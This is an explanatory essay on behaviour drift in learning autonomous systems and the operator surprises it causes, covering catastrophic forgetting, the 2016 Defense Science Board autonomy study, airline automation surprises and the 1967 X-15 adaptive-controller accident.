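# Behaviour drift in learning autonomous systems and the operator surprises it causes

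## How a learning system departs from what its operator expects

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot, a car that keeps itself in its lane, and an agent, which is a system built on a language model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. The operator is anyone who directs the system, supervises it or works beside it. Operators need to anticipate what the system will do. For example, a driver supervising a lane-keeping car has to know roughly which bends it can handle, because there may be little time to react once it fails on one.

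The operator relies on a mental model, an idea of what the system does, when it fails and why. Mental models direct attention to the information that matters and let people predict what will happen next, as Endsley explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Users of machine-learning systems have to build their mental models mostly from experience, because these systems have no readable list of rules to study.

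That works as long as the system keeps doing the same things. A system that learns, adapts or receives updates may start to act differently in a situation the operator has watched it handle many times. This change is behaviour drift, and an action that differs from what the operator expected in that situation is an operator surprise. The US Defense Science Board singled out the problem in a 2016 study of autonomy, and safety engineers now plan for it. *Handling change during operation*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gives adaptation through learning as its example of the changes to expect once a robot is at work.

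Drift and surprise can occur separately. A system may drift in a situation that never comes up again, so nobody notices. A system that has not changed can still surprise an operator whose mental model was wrong from the start, and most of the older evidence comes from cases like this.

### Three routes of change

A trained system turns inputs into actions using its parameters, often called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Traditionally, training ends before the system enters service, so the operator gets a frozen system, meaning one whose parameters do not change while it is in use.

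A system that learns in service changes its parameters or its stored experience in response to what it encounters while in use. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes language models that update some of their own parameters as they read a long text. Another method in the survey has a model answer each unlabelled question several times, treats the majority answer as probably right, and trains the model on it. Hou and colleagues use persistence as the test for this kind of learning. A model that samples ten answers and picks the best uses more computation on that question but is unchanged afterwards. If it saves something to its parameters or stored experience, earlier inputs can influence its later behaviour.

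In periodic retraining, developers train a new version away from operations and then install it in place of the old one. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) distinguishes three updating regimes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. Conventional updating is occasional and usually follows a complaint or an audit. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring but still changes the model in discrete steps. Continuous updating feeds fresh data back into the model without interruption, which brings it close to learning in service. Discrete updates have one advantage for operators, which is that the behaviour changes on a specific date that could in principle be announced.

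Stored memory is the least obvious route to behaviour drift. An agent may keep notes on past tasks, a library of small programs it has written for itself, or a file of standing rules, and consult these before it acts. Hou and colleagues call this surrounding layer the harness, and note that developers or the agent itself can extend any part of it without changing the model's weights. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that writes code for each new skill and saves it for reuse. Strictly, this is also learning in service, since the stored experience changes, but it needs separate treatment because the weights stay fixed. A check of the weights would find no change, even though the agent acts differently from how it did last month. However, people can read and edit a memory file, whereas nobody can tell what a changed weight means from its value.

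### When the world changes and the system does not

A frozen system can also start to fail because of dataset shift, which is separate from drift. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data that developers trained a system on and the data it receives in use. In one of Hatherley's hospital examples, a new version of the records software formats the same patient information differently, and a diagnostic model misreads it. In another, a celebrity announces a rare illness, worried people crowd into clinics, and the mix of patients no longer resembles the one in the training data.

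Under dataset shift, the model would still give the old answer to the old input. An operator can therefore distinguish dataset shift from behaviour drift by rerunning a logged case, with the agent's memory, if it has one, restored to its state at the time, and allowing for any randomness in the system. If the answer is new, the system has drifted. If the answer is the same but performance has dropped, the problem is in the new inputs. The two are easy to confuse in practice because operators usually respond to dataset shift by retraining the model, which can itself cause behaviour drift.

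### Why learning one thing alters another

What a system learns from one situation also affects how it behaves in others, and a system with two weights is enough to show why.

Suppose the system describes every situation by two numbers, its features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and proceeds if the score is above zero; otherwise it stops. The weights are (0.6, −0.4). Situation A has features (1, 1) and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system proceeds, and an operator who has seen this often enough expects it to.

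Now the system trains once on situation C, which has features (0, 1) and a target score of −1. Its present score there is −0.4, so the error, score minus target, is 0.6. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the quantity to reduce is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error times the feature, here (0, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.5, the second weight drops by 0.3, from −0.4 to −0.7, and the first doesn't change. Situation A now scores 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the system stops at A, though nobody retrained it on A. The table adds a situation B for comparison.

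| Situation | Score before | Score after | Action before | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | proceeds | stops |
| B = (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | proceeds | proceeds |
| C = (0, 1) | −0.4 | −0.7 | stops | stops |

At C, the situation it trained on, the system behaves exactly as it did before. An engineer who checks only the new lesson sees the system stop at C, as it should, and has no reason to check A.

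The general rule for this system is short. One training step on a situation c changes the score of any other situation x by

−(learning rate) × (error at c) × (x₁c₁ + x₂c₂).

The last factor measures how much the features used in the two situations overlap. It is 1 for A and C and 0 for B and C, which is why B did not move. In a neural network with billions of weights, the same relation holds approximately for small steps, with slopes in place of features. The operator cannot see this overlap, and two situations that look unrelated to a person may use the same weights.

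### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a system is trained on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives the same explanation as the example above. Training adjusts the parameters to suit the new task, which probably moves them away from the values that suited the old one. People expected some forgetting early on, but McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks trained on one set of data and then another drastically forgot the first, even after only a little training on the second. These results contradicted a 1986 hypothesis that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

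For a long time many researchers thought that neural networks could not avoid this. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed learning on the weights that mattered most for old tasks, and their networks kept their skill at earlier digit-recognition tasks and Atari games while learning new ones. The two-weight system shows the drawback of this protection. If the second weight learns at a quarter of the normal speed, it moves only to −0.475, A still scores 0.125, and the system still proceeds there. But C, which depends on that weight alone, has moved only from −0.4 to −0.475 on its way to −1, so the system has hardly learned the lesson. Specialists call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Large networks have more room to find weights that the old tasks do not need, which is presumably why the method could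 work there.

Researchers disagree about how much today's language models forget. Hou and colleagues cite work by Luo and others in which repeated fine-tuning, meaning further training on narrower data, eroded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The loss was more severe as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and in several kinds of training the larger models forgot less. They attribute the difference to continual-learning research using set-ups unlike the ones developers use to train their products. That is plausible, since developers have been taking countermeasures for years. Hou and colleagues mention InstructGPT, an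 early instruction-following model, whose makers mixed some of the original training signal into the later stage to limit forgetting.

Forgetting is still a problem. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of it to the model's output layer, specifically the entries for word fragments that are missing from the new training data. A small change to the training algorithm for that layer removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably. Repairing the same entries after training recovered less than 5%. The protection therefore has to be in place during training, when the operator is usually not present.

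Most of these figures also measure something narrower than behaviour. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for evaluating forgetting, reviews earlier studies and finds that most tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in real use, and mainly tested factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues give an example of what such tests can miss. If asked who was the president of the United States, a model specialised for programming might reply and then continue into code, even though it may well have kept the fact. Some researchers distinguish real loss from "spurious" forgetting, which a little retraining can undo. The distinction matters a good deal to a developer, but an operator who needs the answer now has the same problem in either case.

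### Path dependence

What a system learns depends on the order of its experience as well as the content. Take two copies of the two-weight system, both starting at (0.6, −0.4), and give each the same two lessons: a target of −1 at C and a target of +1 at A. The first copy trains on C and then A, and ends with weights (1.15, −0.15). The second trains on A and then C, and ends with (1.0, −0.5). Both proceed at A and stop at C, so testing their decisions in those two situations would not reveal a difference. But in a situation with features (1, 3), the first copy scores 0.7 and proceeds, while the second scores −0.5 and stops.

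Learning systems are path dependent, meaning that their behaviour depends on the sequence of experiences they have learned from, so identical units can diverge. Hatherley calls the divergence between copies synchronic variation, and the change in one system over time diachronic evolution. He imagines a doctor who uses the same diagnostic system at two hospitals, each of which updates its copy with data from local patients. The doctor enters the same symptoms and history at both and receives two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot assume that the more recently updated copy is better, because additional training data sometimes lower a model's accuracy.

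Copies diverge in this way only if they learn separately, from different data or from the same data in a different order. A manufacturer who installs one retrained version everywhere avoids this divergence but changes every unit at once. For agents, differences in stored memory are enough to make two with identical weights behave differently towards the person working beside them. In a fleet that learns locally, an operator who moves between units brings expectations formed on a different machine, and a safety test on one unit is weak evidence about the rest.

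### The surprise rate

The size of the mismatch between system and operator can be written as a probability. Let f(x) be the action the system takes in situation x, and m(x) the action the operator predicts. The surprise rate is

S = P[f(x) ≠ m(x)],

where x ranges over the situations met in use, each counted as often as it occurs. Three things in this expression can change over time. Behaviour drift alters f. A change in the surroundings alters how often each x comes up, and may bring in situations about which the operator never had a sound idea. Training, practice and forgetting on the human side alter m.

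S can rise even when a system becomes more accurate. Suppose there are 100 equally common situations and two possible actions, one of them right each time. The old version is right in 80. After years of working with it, its operator knows exactly which 20 it gets wrong and steps in on those, so the surprise rate is zero and the pair make no mistakes. The new version is right in 90, because it corrects 15 of the old errors but introduces 5 new ones. The operator still expects the old version's behaviour and now mispredicts the system in 20 situations. In 15 of them, the operator intervenes needlessly. In the other 5, the operator lets the system carry on because the old version was right in those situations, and the pair make five mistakes.

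Harmon and colleagues count changes case by case for a related reason. They define forgetting, F, as the share of test items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, BT, as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in a benchmark average shows only the difference, BT − F. An operator who predicted the old version perfectly and has not yet adjusted will be surprised on a share of items equal to the sum, BT + F. With more than two possible actions, that share may be higher, since one wrong action can replace another. (Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing, because two models that guess at random between two options will show an F of 25% although neither had learned anything.) Update compatibility, the share of the old successes that the new version keeps, is 75 out of 80 in the example.

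Learning can also lower the surprise rate when the system adapts towards what its operator expects, which brings f closer to m. S weighs all surprises equally, so a dangerous surprise in a situation that arises once in ten thousand hours barely changes S. Such rare but dangerous surprises have been a large part of the difficulty in aviation, where mismatches between behaviour and expectation have been studied longest.

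### Automation surprise in the cockpit

From the 1980s, airliners carried flight management systems, computers that can fly a whole programmed route and switch between many control modes on the way. Pilots working with them asked questions that became well known among researchers, such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as a situation in which what the automation does or fails to do surprises the crew. It begins when the crew is wrong about what the system is set up to do. Crews seldom discover the error from the displays, and more often discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, which may leave too little time to recover.

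Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected such cases from pilots of the Boeing 737-300; 135 of the 887 pilots they approached replied. In one case, the computer followed its logic throughout but still surprised the crew. Air traffic control had told them to level off lower than planned, and they complied but did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft did not descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started down, the computer descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, and the episode set off an alert at air traffic control.

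Experience did not eliminate these surprises. In an earlier survey by Wiener, cited by Sarter and Woods, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots in a simulator and asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles return the engines to take-off power unless the pilot disconnects the throttles. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Most of the pilots were experienced, and this gap in their knowledge had probably never caused them trouble because aborted take-offs are rare.

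According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the system acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing is weak. Their evidence comes from systems that did not learn, so it does not directly establish anything about systems that do. They also found that most breakdowns ended harmlessly because crews had developed workarounds. But a workaround depends on knowing how the machine behaves, so it can go out of date when that behaviour changes.

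One finding from the 1993 report is closer to behaviour drift. Fifty-four of the pilots' reports concerned data entry, and many of these problems arose because three slightly different versions of the software were in service at once, and one version would reject an entry that another accepted. This happened most often on approach, when pilots had little time to enter a new altitude restriction, and in some cases it contributed to altitude violations. No machine learning was involved, but pilots moved between aircraft that looked alike and behaved differently, as Hatherley's doctor does between hospitals.

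Endsley, a specialist in how operators keep track of automated systems, extends the argument to AI. A machine-learning system is harder to understand than a conventional autopilot because even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it responds to. If it also changes over time, users can no longer rely on the experience that shaped their mental model, and they may not notice the change. She cites research in which people formed badly mistaken ideas of how AI systems worked and then resisted correction. Her article is a review, and the step from cockpit automation to learning systems is an inference, not backed by an experiment comparing a learning system with an identical one that does not change. The inference is still reasonable, because the 737 pilots had gaps in their understanding of the automation even though it did not change and they had, on average, several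 hundred hours on the aircraft.

Her remedies include displays that show the system's current abilities, refresher training when those abilities change, and new tests with human users before each deployment. The last two suit periodic retraining, because they can be scheduled around the release of each new version. A system that learns in service, or an agent that adds to its notes daily, has no release dates to schedule them around.

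## The 2016 defence study that named the problem and proposed two remedies

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) considered machines that keep learning after they enter service, and called the surprises they might cause "teammate surprise". The Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, wanted the armed forces to adopt autonomous systems faster. The Pentagon's head of acquisition had asked it what stood in the way of wider military use of autonomy, and much of its answer concerned trust. It raised surprise as one of several problems that could lead operators to trust a system too much or too little.

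### Earlier defence work

In 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* reported that commanders and operators did not trust unmanned systems to work as intended in every situation, partly because of gaps in testing and training. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed prototypes into the field before they finished formal testing, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The Air Force trained Predator drone crew members for ten months and the Army for three, and neither had a high-fidelity simulator.

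The 2012 report also warned that scripted tests would not be enough, because autonomous software reacts to its surroundings and makes choices that nobody has scripted. This is a problem even with a frozen system. To build trust, the report proposed training people and machines together, just as any other crew would train, except that the remedy for a machine's poor performance may be to modify its software, whereas a human crew would change its tactics. Modifying the software can itself cause behaviour drift.

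Endsley wrote the first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), on human-machine teams, while she was the service's chief scientist. Her successor, Zacharias, gave a 2016 slide presentation, also titled *Autonomous Horizons*, in which he recommended extensive joint training so that people and machines could form mental models of each other. The training would cover both normal operation and what happens when the system is compromised. One of his slides came from the Defense Science Board, which had not yet published its new study. The slide stated that systems will change through learning, "changing operator expectations". The published study states that operators' expectations may not keep up with the system, though the slide's wording could be read as saying that they do.

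### Two remedies for teammate surprise

The Defense Science Board argued that learning will change the behaviour of many autonomous systems, that their performance may then differ from what operators expect, and that the difference may surprise those operators during operations. In the notation of the surprise rate, f has changed while m has stayed the same.

Both remedies help people know what to expect from the system. The first is a training history, a record of the system's "experience or competencies" that its human teammates can read. The Board compared this with the way military personnel use a colleague's service history and rank. The second is mission rehearsal, in which the person and the machine practise missions together and form expectations based on what each can currently do.

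A later chapter proposes a more ambitious remedy, a "design and training pedigree" to help people anticipate new behaviour as the system evolves. A history can show that a drone has trained on 200 landings in crosswinds, but the reader also needs to know how the drone generalises from those landings to predict what it will do in a kind of wind it has never encountered.

The Board did not specify what the record should contain, who would keep it, or how often a team should rehearse. It offered no experimental evidence for either remedy, and neither appears in the table summarising its 26 recommendations. Researchers have since proposed formats for such records and tested joint practice in the laboratory.

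The Board noted that a deployed machine might continue to learn within set bounds or might be restricted to the behaviour it was trained for. The second option, a frozen system, is simpler than either remedy and cannot surprise its teammates through learning between updates. The Board's reason for wanting adaptation is fairly clear, since it expected military systems to work in unmapped places against opponents trying to defeat them. But it did not compare the two options or weigh that benefit against the risk of surprising operators.

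### Why one round of testing is not enough

The Defense Science Board argued that nobody can exhaustively test software that learns, because its behaviour depends on the sequence of inputs it has received.

If a system meets only ten kinds of situation and always responds to each in the same way, ten tests cover it. If it instead learns from every encounter, in a way that depends on their order, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible histories after five encounters, and checking all ten situations after each history takes a million tests. Many of those histories will leave the system behaving identically, but the testers cannot know in advance which ones.

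The Board proposed evaluating such systems repeatedly throughout their lives. This makes the problem manageable because testers only have to test the system as it is now, rather than after every history it might have had. In the example, that takes ten tests again. But the results apply only to that unit, and only until it next learns something. Real systems also meet far more than ten kinds of situation. Even for software that does not learn, the Board recommended simulating thousands of cases and then using real trials to check that the simulation is accurate at the extremes.

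Pentagon practice didn't suit repeated evaluation. It kept development testing strictly separate from operational testing, whereas the Board wanted a continuous cycle in which developers build, test and modify a system even after it is in the field. The Board also pointed out that there may be no single correct answer to test against, because with experience the software may find a better solution than the one the testers expected. A test that counts every departure from the old answer as a failure would reject the improvement, though even an improvement would surprise an operator who expected the old answer.

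The Board's recommendation on modular software fits badly with all this. It asked for modules that developers can upgrade without full regression testing, the rerunning of all old tests after a change. Good boundaries between modules can limit the effects of an upgrade in conventional software, but a learned module may have no such boundaries inside it. In the two-weight system, only repeating the old test at A would have revealed the change there. Testers could rerun every old test for the module that changed, but other modules that rely on its output may also start to behave differently.

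### A trial in logistics

The Defense Science Board proposed testing its approach on software that plans military supplies. When a unit requests parts, there may be several acceptable ways to deliver them, and planners can score each one on packing, urgency and transport. Experts can also judge a plan quickly.

Developers would give operators the basic planning functions early and add more in later releases, such as sending supplies before anyone asks because bad weather is due in a week. Between releases, the software would run through simulated scenarios that included human mistakes, and the test system would track whether the software's plans were improving. Developers would strictly control which version was in use and return to the previous one when users found the new behaviour unacceptable.

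This suits periodic retraining well. If the software also learns between releases, its behaviour no longer depends only on its version, and two depots running the same release may get different plans. Rolling it back then requires a saved copy of what it had learned by an earlier date, and discards everything it has learned since, good and bad. Operators who had got used to the new behaviour also have to readjust to the old.

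The proposed scores measure the quality of plans but not how well operators can predict them. Software that ships supplies early might score very well and still confuse a supply officer who hasn't ordered anything. The users' power to reject a release partly makes up for this, because they can object to behaviour that scores well. Logistics is also a relatively safe first application, because people can inspect a delivery plan before anyone loads a truck, whereas a weapon or a vehicle may act before its operator has time to object. The Board acknowledged that other applications would be harder to test.

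### Showing operators a new function before it goes live

Another proposal in the study addresses surprise more directly, although the Defense Science Board presented it mainly as a tool for testing. Some military systems, including the Navy's Aegis combat system, have a second processor running beside the one in control. Engineers can install a new function there, and operators can see what it would do before it controls anything. The same hardware can check commands, record data for later analysis and support mission rehearsal.

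The most useful cases for operators are those where the two processors disagree, because each shows them a behaviour that is about to change while the old version is still in control. The method also works for a system that learns in service, provided the learning takes place on the second processor and is transferred to the first only after someone approves it. The system then changes through a series of updates with release dates instead of continuously.

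It has two limits. The second processor encounters only the situations that come up during the trial, so changes in behaviour in rare situations will probably stay hidden. Its inputs also result from the old version's actions. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the operator sees the different choice but not what would have followed.

A robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a related technique. When the link to a robot was too poor for live updates, operators could watch a simulation that predicted what the robot would do. For a learning system, the simulation would have to learn along with the robot, or operators would come to expect behaviour the robot no longer showed. The Board had found that some defence programmes did not update their models even for ordinary design changes.

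### Teaching a system the wrong lesson

An adversary can also cause behaviour drift on purpose. A system that learns from experience may adjust its estimates of how likely events are, and the Defense Science Board warned that an adversary could "mis-train" it by presenting misleading circumstances.

For example, suppose a harbour patrol system has met 20 approaching boats, of which 2 were hostile. It estimates the chance of hostility at 10%, and it intercepts every boat while this estimate is above 5%. An adversary then sends 40 harmless boats. The estimate falls to 2 in 60, or about 3.3%, and the system stops intercepting. Nobody has broken into the software, and every observation it learned from was accurate.

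The Board's proposed defences included checking sensor data against reality, comparing the system with a baseline, and having friendly experts attack it to find its weaknesses. Checking the sensors would not help in the harbour, because the boats were real. Comparing the system with an unchanged copy would show that its behaviour had changed, but legitimate learning also changes behaviour, so a person would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate. A training history could make matters worse, because it would correctly show that the system's experience had grown from 20 boats to 60, and an operator might trust it more as a result.

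### Weapons that no longer "just work"

The Defense Science Board accepted that this would make work for operators, who would have to stop expecting weapons that "just work" out of the box and spend time shaping systems that keep evolving. In return, each system would become better suited to its operator's mission and style.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone who stays with the same machine. But military personnel change posts, and whoever takes over inherits a system shaped by a predecessor. The Board also suggested transferring data between copies of a program so that each has more to learn from. This is sensible engineering, but a system may then change because of events its own operator never saw, so the operator's close involvement protects less against surprise than the Board's account suggests.

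### Does the comparison with a service record hold?

The comparison works best at a handover like this. A commander can get some idea of a new sergeant from the sergeant's record before seeing them work, and an operator could do the same with a machine. If a drone's history includes no flights in icing conditions, its operator knows to watch it closely there, even without understanding how it learns.

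Interpreting a person's record depends on a great deal that the record leaves out. A person who holds a rank has had training that many colleagues share, and people know roughly how other people learn. A pilot who can land a helicopter on a moving ship can almost certainly land it on a runway, but success at a harder task gives no such assurance about a learning system. The Defense Science Board listed among the barriers to trust that a machine's reasoning may take a "strikingly different path" from a person's, but it did not apply the point to its own analogy. The same objection applies to its suggestion that research on approving machines could start from the way people come to trust other people, who also learn. Examiners can pass a pilot after a limited number of tests partly because they know how pilots usually fail.

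Machines can also change much faster than people. A person's record from last year is usually still a fair guide to them, but an update or a data transfer can change a machine overnight. A training history would therefore need to specify exactly which version of the machine it describes and, if the system learns in service, the moment at which the description applied.

The phrase "experience or competencies" also covers two different kinds of record. A list of experiences stays true after later training, but it is hard to interpret. If it left out the order, it would be the same for both copies of the two-weight system, and even with the order, an operator would have to do the calculation. A list of competencies is easier to read, but any later lesson may make an entry false. Rank is closer to a list of competencies, because someone assesses a person before promoting them. The equivalent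 for a machine would be to retest its listed competencies after each significant change. A useful training history therefore depends on the repeated testing that the Board called for elsewhere in the study, though the Board did not connect the two.

Rehearsal avoids the problem of interpretation, since the operator watches what the system actually does, but it can miss the situations that would surprise the operator. If S is the surprise rate, and a rehearsal draws n independent situations from the same mix as real missions, the chance that no surprise occurs is (1 − S)ⁿ. If S is 1% and n is 50, that chance is about 60%, so most rehearsals would go smoothly and leave the operator's mistaken expectations intact. A 95% chance of seeing at least one surprise would take about 300 situations. Planners can improve the odds by concentrating on difficult situations and on those where the system has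 recently changed, if they can identify them.

A system that learns in service may also learn during rehearsal, and then behave slightly differently on the mission than it did when its operator practised with it. Engineers could prevent this by freezing its learning until the mission is over.

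## An early adaptive flight controller and the X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a single-seat, rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it. The third of the three X-15s had a controller that adjusted itself in flight, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

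The MH-96 is a minimal example of a system that learns in service. It adapted three numbers, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and could revise them within seconds.

### Why one gain would not do

Each of these numbers was a gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. If the nose is rising one degree per second faster than the pilot asked, the pitch gain determines how far the tail surfaces move to correct it. The effect of that movement depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with air density and the square of the speed. On flights with the MH-96, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971).

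The controller's corrections take effect slightly late because the tail takes time to move. If they are also too strong, the aircraft overshoots, the controller overcorrects, and the aircraft oscillates. Whether this happens depends on the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness. Suppose oscillation begins when this product exceeds 8. The gain can then be at most 0.2 in dense air, where the tail's effectiveness is 40, and at most 0.8 in thinner air, where the effectiveness is 10. A controller fixed at 0.2 would respond at a quarter of the possible strength in the thin air, while one fixed at 0.8 would reach four times the limit in the dense air.

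The MH-96 was designed to keep its gain close to the critical gain, the level at which oscillation begins, so that the aircraft would respond to the stick in the same way at any altitude. Adjusting the controller to keep the aircraft's behaviour constant ought to make surprises less likely.

This turned out to be less necessary than the designers had assumed. The other two X-15s had conventional systems with fixed gains, and pilots rated their handling about as highly as the adaptive aircraft's except where dynamic pressure was low. A pilot's assessment in the 1971 report describes the adaptive aircraft as "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it damped oscillations earlier. But Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, argued that engineers could simply switch between a few preset gains if one was not enough.

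### The adaptation rule

For pitch, the controller worked as follows:

1. The pilot's stick movement passes through a model of the desired response, which turns it into a target rate of rotation. The model has a time constant of half a second, so it covers about 63% of a requested change in that time.
2. A gyroscope measures the actual rate. The controller multiplies the difference by the gain and moves the tail accordingly.
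3. A filter examines the signal driving the tail and passes only oscillations near the frequency at which the control loop becomes unstable.
4. A circuit converts the filtered oscillation into a steady voltage proportional to its size, and compares this with a fixed reference.
5. If the oscillation is larger than the reference, motors turn the gain down. If it is smaller, they turn the gain up.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

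y = |filtered output| − k,

where k is the reference. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

The rule used no measurements of speed, altitude or air density. That was part of its appeal, since engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. However, anything that added or hid oscillation at the monitored frequency also changed the gain. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could all push the gain too low. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at the minimum gain.

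A gain that is too high is more dangerous. A large, slow command can saturate the electronics, holding the signal at its maximum and removing the small oscillation on top of it. The gain then rises past its critical value and the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation grows until the tail is moving as fast as its actuators allow, then continues as a self-sustaining limit cycle. NASA's 1971 report describes two flights on which saturation made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch was using all the available movement.

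Pilots hardly noticed the adaptation in normal flight. Most of their comments concerned a fixed feature called rate command, in which the stick sets a rate of rotation and the aircraft otherwise holds its attitude. A pilot landing a conventional X-15 kept pulling back on the stick as the speed fell, but in the adaptive aircraft he had to push forward abruptly after levelling out to keep it from climbing. Thompson and Welsh report that pilots found this very unnatural and learned to trim the nose down beforehand.

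### Flight 3-65

Adams was making the aircraft's 65th flight, with a planned peak of 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the X-15 left the B-52 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, a motor driving a probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The motor was an off-the-shelf part that had worked at lower altitudes. NASA (2015) explains that it contained a high-voltage component the designers had not known about, which arced in thin air.

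The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. The MH-96 also used the average gain to switch the reaction controls on and off. These small rockets turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the system armed the rockets when the gain reached its 90% level and disarmed them when it fell to 60%, to save fuel. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets were off for nearly all of the flight outside the atmosphere.

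Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the rockets had cut out, and he would have had trouble feeling it because the tail was still effective when they first did. Later, according to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets had just come back on each time he was due to manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded. During development, engineers had seen sharp stick movements cut off the rockets in ballistic flight. They filtered out the pilot's slow inputs and made the switching tolerate brief dips in gain, but these changes did not protect against minutes of electrical noise.

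At 10:31:34, with two malfunction lights on, Adams switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. The instrument did not show which mode it was in. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*.

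At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick on his left. Barshi and colleagues find that his corrections from then on were consistent with reading the display as if it were in its normal mode. He turned the nose further from the direction of flight, until the aircraft was travelling sideways and went into a spin. Thompson and Welsh put the start of the spin at 240,000 feet, while *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

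The ground controllers could have warned Adams that something was wrong. Their data had become erratic when the arcing began, and one of them had reported that he seemed to have a control problem. But they assumed Adams knew more than they did, and at 10:33:25 they told him he was in "real good shape". He reported the spin 36 seconds later. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues treat vertigo as speculation and found no evidence that it affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

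The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Adams's control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability may both have helped it recover. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation had masked the small oscillations that normally reduce the gain, and all three gains had risen to their maximum. The pitch gain needed to fall as the air grew denser, but it did not. Within seven seconds the tail was swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at its maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up.

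### How much was the adaptation to blame?

The electrical fault began the sequence, and the display probably led Adams to turn the wrong way. But he had survived the spin before the limit cycle started. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from that oscillation. They think it would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. They also think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when it saw clear signs of malfunction.

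Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptation was not solely responsible but "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. That seems fair, since adaptation contributed twice, first by turning electrical noise into a loss of rocket control and later by leaving the pitch gain too high. An X-15 with fixed gains could still have suffered from the noise, which at one point disengaged the pitch and roll servos altogether, but the noise could not have changed its gains.

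Other parts of the accident involved automation that did not adapt. The misread display resembles the automation surprises that airline crews later reported. About ten seconds into the spin, a safety circuit also cut the yaw-rate signal to the damper, again with no indication to Adams. It did this because it treated any yaw faster than 20 degrees per second as a sign of a failed gyroscope.

The clearest operator surprise caused by adaptation was that Adams's usual stick failed to fire the rockets most of the time, though he had every reason to expect it to at that altitude. He did not say the aircraft seemed "squirrelly" until 10:33:39, about two and a half minutes after the noise began. The final oscillation is a less clear case. He must have felt it, but he had no indication that the gain was causing it, and the violent motion may have kept him from turning the gain down by hand. Expecting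 the oscillation would not have saved the aircraft unless the pilot also knew to reduce the gain and was able to do so.

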